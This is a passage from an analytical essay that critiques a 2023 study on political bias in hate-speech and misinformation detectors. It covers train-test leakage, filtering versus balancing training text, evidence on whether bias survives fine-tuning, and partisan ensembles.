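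A third example has the opposite problem, since the dataset labels it as not fake. The passage discusses Barack Obama's description of the economist Jonathan Gruber as "some adviser who never worked on our staff", and it includes the words "we rate it mostly false". PolitiFact gave the claim that rating in Contorno's *Barack Obama says MIT professor Jonathan Gruber was just 'some adviser'* (2014). The passage appears to come from a shortened version that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution printed as *Obama seriously understates role of Gruber in Obamacare* (2014). Excluding PolitiFact's own site did not keep out reprints like this one. The left-leaning models flagged the passage, so they were marked wrong.

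These are three of the paper's eight misinformation examples. Authors presumably pick examples that make their point clearly, so the rest of the data may well be as confusing.

### How the detectors scored so well

Unmodified RoBERTa reached 88.8% balanced accuracy, which is surprisingly high for labels this loosely connected to the text. It even labeled both the Trump and the Sanders passages "fake", although nothing in either passage shows that it is fake.

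Other researchers' systems did much worse on the same data. The best system in *Hierarchical Multi-head Attentive Network for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection* judged about 69% of the claims correctly, even though it had the claim, the articles, the speaker and the publishers. Popat and colleagues' system judged 67% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones correctly. The comparison is rough because both systems represent words with an older method than RoBERTa's, and they judged claims while RoBERTa judged single articles.

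A likely reason for the gap is that the 2023 detectors were trained on labeled articles about most of the claims they were tested on. Feng and colleagues' training, development and test sets contain almost exactly 70%, 10% and 20% of the articles, as a random split of individual articles would produce. A split that kept all the articles about each claim together would rarely come so close to those percentages. Because there are about eight articles per claim, a random split puts articles with the same claim and label as most test articles in the training set. A detector could then do well by matching a test article to a claim from training and reusing its label, without learning anything general about misinformation.

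If that is what happened, the differences between outlets may partly reflect which stories each model memorized best. This would be fairly easy to check by splitting the data so that no claim appears in both the training and test sets, then fine-tuning the detectors again.

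## Two responses: removing political text or combining models

If partisan text makes detectors unequal, developers could try removing political opinion from the training data. Feng and colleagues reject that response and propose combining models with different leanings. Their combined detectors were more accurate, but this supports only part of the case against removal, because Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the errors were spread more equally across groups or news outlets.

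### The dilemma

The argument against removal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary political opinion, with nothing hateful or toxic in it, can make a detector's errors unequal.
2. Filtering that opinion out of the training data risks "censorship and exclusion from political participation".
3. Keeping it in leaves the unfairness in place.
4. So no language model can be entirely free of bias.

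Feng and colleagues wrote in the paper that filtering "might not be applicable in real-world settings". They were more definite after publication, writing in a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that political opinions "cannot be filtered" and that keeping them "inevitably leads to unfairness".

Park made the same argument in MIT Technology Review's *AI language models are rife with different political biases* (2023). OpenAI had described any political biases in its chatbot as "bugs, not features", but Park disagreed, saying, "We believe no language model can be entirely free from political biases." Soroush Vosoughi, a Dartmouth computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that cleaning the data is not enough, but for a practical reason. He said that a vast dataset is very hard to clean completely, and that models readily pick up any slight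 biases that remain.

Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov object to removing opinion, but they accept some cleaning and ran a hate-speech filter over their own partisan text. Such a filter has to separate hate speech from opinion. One post in their test data, labeled hateful, argues that marriage can only be between a man and a woman and that people who think otherwise deserve pity. Both left-leaning models flagged it and neither right-leaning model did, so a developer who used one of these detectors as a filter would be making a political choice.

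### Balancing the text instead

The first premise holds in a limited form. Partisan text did change the detectors' errors, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of opinions from that of other differences between the outlets and forums. Feng and colleagues blame "subtle imbalances in data distributions", but each partisan model's extra training text came from one side only, so the effect of a slight imbalance is unknown.

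The second premise needs another step, because deleting a post from a training set does not delete it from the internet, and its author can still publish and vote. Filtering would exclude people from politics only if it made models serve them worse, for instance by wrongly removing more of their posts. This is plausible, but Feng and colleagues never trained a model on text with the political opinion removed, so they did not measure what harm filtering would do or whether it would make the detectors more equal.

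The third premise is the weakest, because developers can balance the political text instead of keeping it as it is or removing it. The team already had left-leaning and right-leaning collections of similar size, and could have trained one model on both. That model might have had smaller gaps than either partisan model, or it might have had some of the faults of each. The team did not build that detector, or one from its centrist text, so the experiment does not show that a balanced mix is unfair. The paper treats filtering and augmentation together, but the censorship objection is weaker against augmentation, because adding text to an underrepresented side excludes nobody.

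There are still good reasons to doubt that balancing would fully work. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that moderate views are also a political position, so the middle of the spectrum is not neutral. They add that the quality of information may differ between viewpoints, in which case equal representation could let in more misinformation. A balance between the American left and right would also mean little in most other countries. And outsiders would find it hard to check a company's claim to have balanced its data. Park told MIT Technology Review that they cannot know why models lean differently, because companies do not share details of their data and methods.

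These objections make perfect balance unlikely, but balancing could still shrink the gaps, which is what a platform would care about. A detector could fall short of being "entirely free" of bias and still treat groups almost equally.

### How much bias survives fine-tuning

Whether changing the training text is worthwhile also depends on how much of a detector's unfairness comes from pretraining. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) had already tested this, also with RoBERTa, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned the model to predict a person's occupation from an online biography and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

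For each task, they measured bias before and after fine-tuning. In the occupation task, they measured how strongly RoBERTa linked "he" or "she" with each job. After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier recognized the occupation in biographies of people described as "he" and as "she". In the toxicity task, they measured how much RoBERTa associated negative words with terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", and then how often the fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing those terms as toxic.

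They then added random noise to the model's word representations, applied an algorithm meant to remove bias, or skipped pretraining altogether. The final classifiers' biases changed little. However strongly the researchers applied the algorithm, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations was much the same, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxicity, the correlation was weaker, at 0.64, and the typical bias shrank modestly, but the largest biases did not shrink.

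The fine-tuning data statistically explained more of the final bias than the pretrained model did. In the toxicity task, a 10% rise in the toxic share of an identity term's mentions was associated with a 6.3% rise in false alarms, compared with a 3.7% rise for a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations.

Pretraining still mattered. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93, while the pattern disappeared in the model without pretraining. Their pretrained classifier even labeled the single word "gay" as toxic. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned the word's use as an insult from its original training text.

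The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues gave all their detectors the same fine-tuning data, so comparing them could not show how much bias that data caused. That bias would appear as weaknesses the detectors share, and the gaps in recall between target groups were larger than the gaps between models. Hate speech against some groups may be harder to detect, but this pattern is roughly what one would expect if pretraining text had a real but secondary effect. In that case, removing political opinion from the pretraining text would leave most of the inequality in place.

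The kind of intervention may matter too. Steed and colleagues altered an existing model's internal representations, while Feng and colleagues changed the text that models learned from. Altering the representations can improve a model's score on a pronoun test without removing every association that a classifier later uses.

More recent evidence suggests that pretraining plays a larger role, though in a different kind of unfairness. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted political texts in 37 languages. They used perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict, and close variants of it. The models came in five pairs, each with a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions.

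In party manifestos in ten languages, the models generally predicted social-democratic texts best and nationalist and radical-right texts worst. On a ranking scale from 0 to 4, where equal treatment would put every party family at 2, social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3 and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8. In speeches from the European Parliament, the models did best on the large center-left and center-right groups and worse on several smaller ones, including the Greens and the liberals, so the pattern was not simply left against right.

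Instruction training barely changed which parliamentary groups' speeches were harder to predict. Across the groups, perplexity in the base and instruction-trained versions correlated at 0.97 or higher, so Lerner and Yvon trace the inequality to pretraining. Groups whose speeches were harder to predict also tended to get worse machine translations.

This gives some support to the worry about exclusion. If models handle a party's language badly because their training data contains too little of it, filtering out more political text could make them handle it even worse. But Lerner and Yvon had no access to the training data, so they could not check that explanation. A party's text may also be hard to predict because its style is unusual, which makes equal perplexity a debatable standard of fairness. Lerner and Yvon did not test whether the models misclassify these parties' texts as hateful or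 false.

### The partisan ensemble

Feng and colleagues propose combining the partisan models in what they call a partisan ensemble, rather than changing the data. Each model classifies the same post or article, and the system merges the results into one decision, so that the outcome does not depend on a single political perspective.

Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov do not say how the models are combined. One option is a majority vote. Another is averaging the models' probabilities, which would give more weight to confident predictions. The choice affects what kind of mistakes the system makes. Flagging a post when any one model flags it would catch more hate speech but raise more false alarms, while requiring all the models to agree would do the reverse.

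The scores did improve. These are balanced accuracies in percent:

| Detector | Hate-Identity | Hate-Demographic | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Average partisan model | 88.58 | 89.83 | 87.24 |
| Best partisan model | 88.78 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Partisan ensemble | 90.21 | 91.84 | 90.88 |

The ensemble beats the best partisan model by 1.43, 1.65 and 2.27 points on the three datasets, and makes about a fifth fewer errors on misinformation. It also beats unmodified RoBERTa on all three. The paper gives no margins of error for the ensemble, but the gains are several times larger than the margins for single models.

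The results do not establish Feng and colleagues' claim that the improvement comes from diverse political perspectives, because combining almost any set of reasonably good detectors tends to help. If three detectors are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 68.1% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 27.9%. A majority vote is therefore right 96% of the time, whatever the detectors' politics.

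Real detectors share many of their mistakes, so combining them helps less. Suppose all three detectors misclassify the same nine posts in every hundred, and each makes three more mistakes at random on the rest. Each is still 88% accurate, and their majority vote is right about 90.7% of the time. That gain of about 2.7 points is close to the improvement in the table, and it requires no political differences between the detectors.

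The study did not include a control ensemble of politically similar models, such as four copies of News-Left trained with different random starting points. If the partisan ensemble beat that one, political diversity would explain part of its gain. A control made of several copies of unmodified RoBERTa would take even less compute, because they need only fine-tuning.

The paper's examples make the political explanation harder to accept if the ensemble used a simple vote. The paper prints 23 posts and articles on which the partisan models disagreed. On 22 of them, both left-leaning models gave one answer and both right-leaning models gave the other, so a vote among the four would tie. A simple vote would correct mistakes that one model makes alone, but it could not settle disagreements between left and right. Averaging probabilities could break these ties, but only in favor of the more confident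 side.

The more serious omission is evidence on whether the ensemble is fairer. The paper shows that similar overall scores hid unequal errors in single detectors, yet it gives only overall scores for the ensemble, with no results by target group or news outlet. The ensemble might have narrowed the gaps, or it might have improved most on groups that the detectors already judged well. On hate against Christians, where the right-leaning models missed fewer posts, it could easily have scored between the two sides, better than News-Left and worse than News-Right. Combining models also does little about weaknesses they all share, such as their low recall for hate against women.

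Feng and colleagues note that running several models takes more computing power and that people may have to settle disagreements between the models. The paper does not report how often the models disagreed, so the work of settling disagreements is hard to estimate, but it could be a serious obstacle for a large platform.

### Strategic pretraining

The other proposal is to use political leaning deliberately. To detect hate speech from white supremacist groups, for example, a developer might further pretrain a model on text from communities that criticize white supremacy. Feng and colleagues did not test this and acknowledge that suitable text may be hard to assemble.

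The idea rests on their claim that models are more sensitive to hate speech and misinformation from political perspectives other than their own. The experiment provides no evidence of this for hate speech, because the dataset records whom a post attacks but not its author's politics. The results by news outlet are closer to the claim but rest on very few articles. Gururangan and colleagues' work on further pretraining suggests a different choice of text, since their gains came from material that resembled the task, which here would mean posts by white supremacists. A useful test would compare the two kinds of text.

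### Later work on pluralism and neutrality

All four authors of the 2023 study later returned to the idea of combining models. With three new co-authors, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, reused the six collections of partisan and centrist text from the earlier study, this time to train six small "community" models based on Mistral-7B. A larger model then draws on the community models' comments in one of three ways:

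- To give a range of views, it summarizes all the comments in one answer.
- To answer from a particular standpoint, such as a Republican's, it picks the comment that best reflects that standpoint and builds on it.
- To reflect a whole population, it works out a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment and takes a weighted average. The weights could be, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

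Unlike the 2023 paper, *Modular Pluralism* explains how the system combines the models. It also makes more informative comparisons, including one with a version that consults only the most relevant community model. In one test, the larger model had to predict the most common survey answer among Americans with a given characteristic, such as their party, religion or income. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the full system was right 56.4% of the time, against 53.1% for the best alternative. With Llama 2 13B, the figures were 50.8% and 45.6%. The improvement was largest for political party, as one might expect from community models trained on partisan text.

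These tests measured how well a chatbot represents different opinions. They did not cover hate speech or misinformation detection, so they do not provide the evidence missing for the partisan ensemble. A chatbot can include several views in one answer, but a moderation system eventually has to leave a post up or take it down.

In their 2025 paper on neutrality, Fisher and colleagues, including Feng, Park and Tsvetkov, develop Park's view that bias is unavoidable. They argue that true political neutrality is impossible but that systems can approximate it to different degrees. They describe eight ways of doing so, from refusing to answer to presenting all reasonable views, each with a drawback. Refusing withholds information, for example, and presenting many views can lend weak ones undeserved credibility. One approach, "neutrality through diversity", relies on people having access to many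 systems with different, openly disclosed leanings. That gives users a choice of chatbot, but someone whose post is removed usually has no say in which detector the platform uses.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how chatbots handle political questions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of the opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own, and human reviewers agreed with 75% of its labels in a small sample. This test did not include content moderation either.

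Their most practical suggestion for detectors is a "political nutrition label" disclosing a system's leanings and their likely sources. This fits Park's remark to MIT Technology Review that "There is no fairness without awareness". However, Fisher and colleagues caution that biased models can still influence people who know about the bias. For a hate-speech detector, a useful label would list missed posts and false alarms for each target group.
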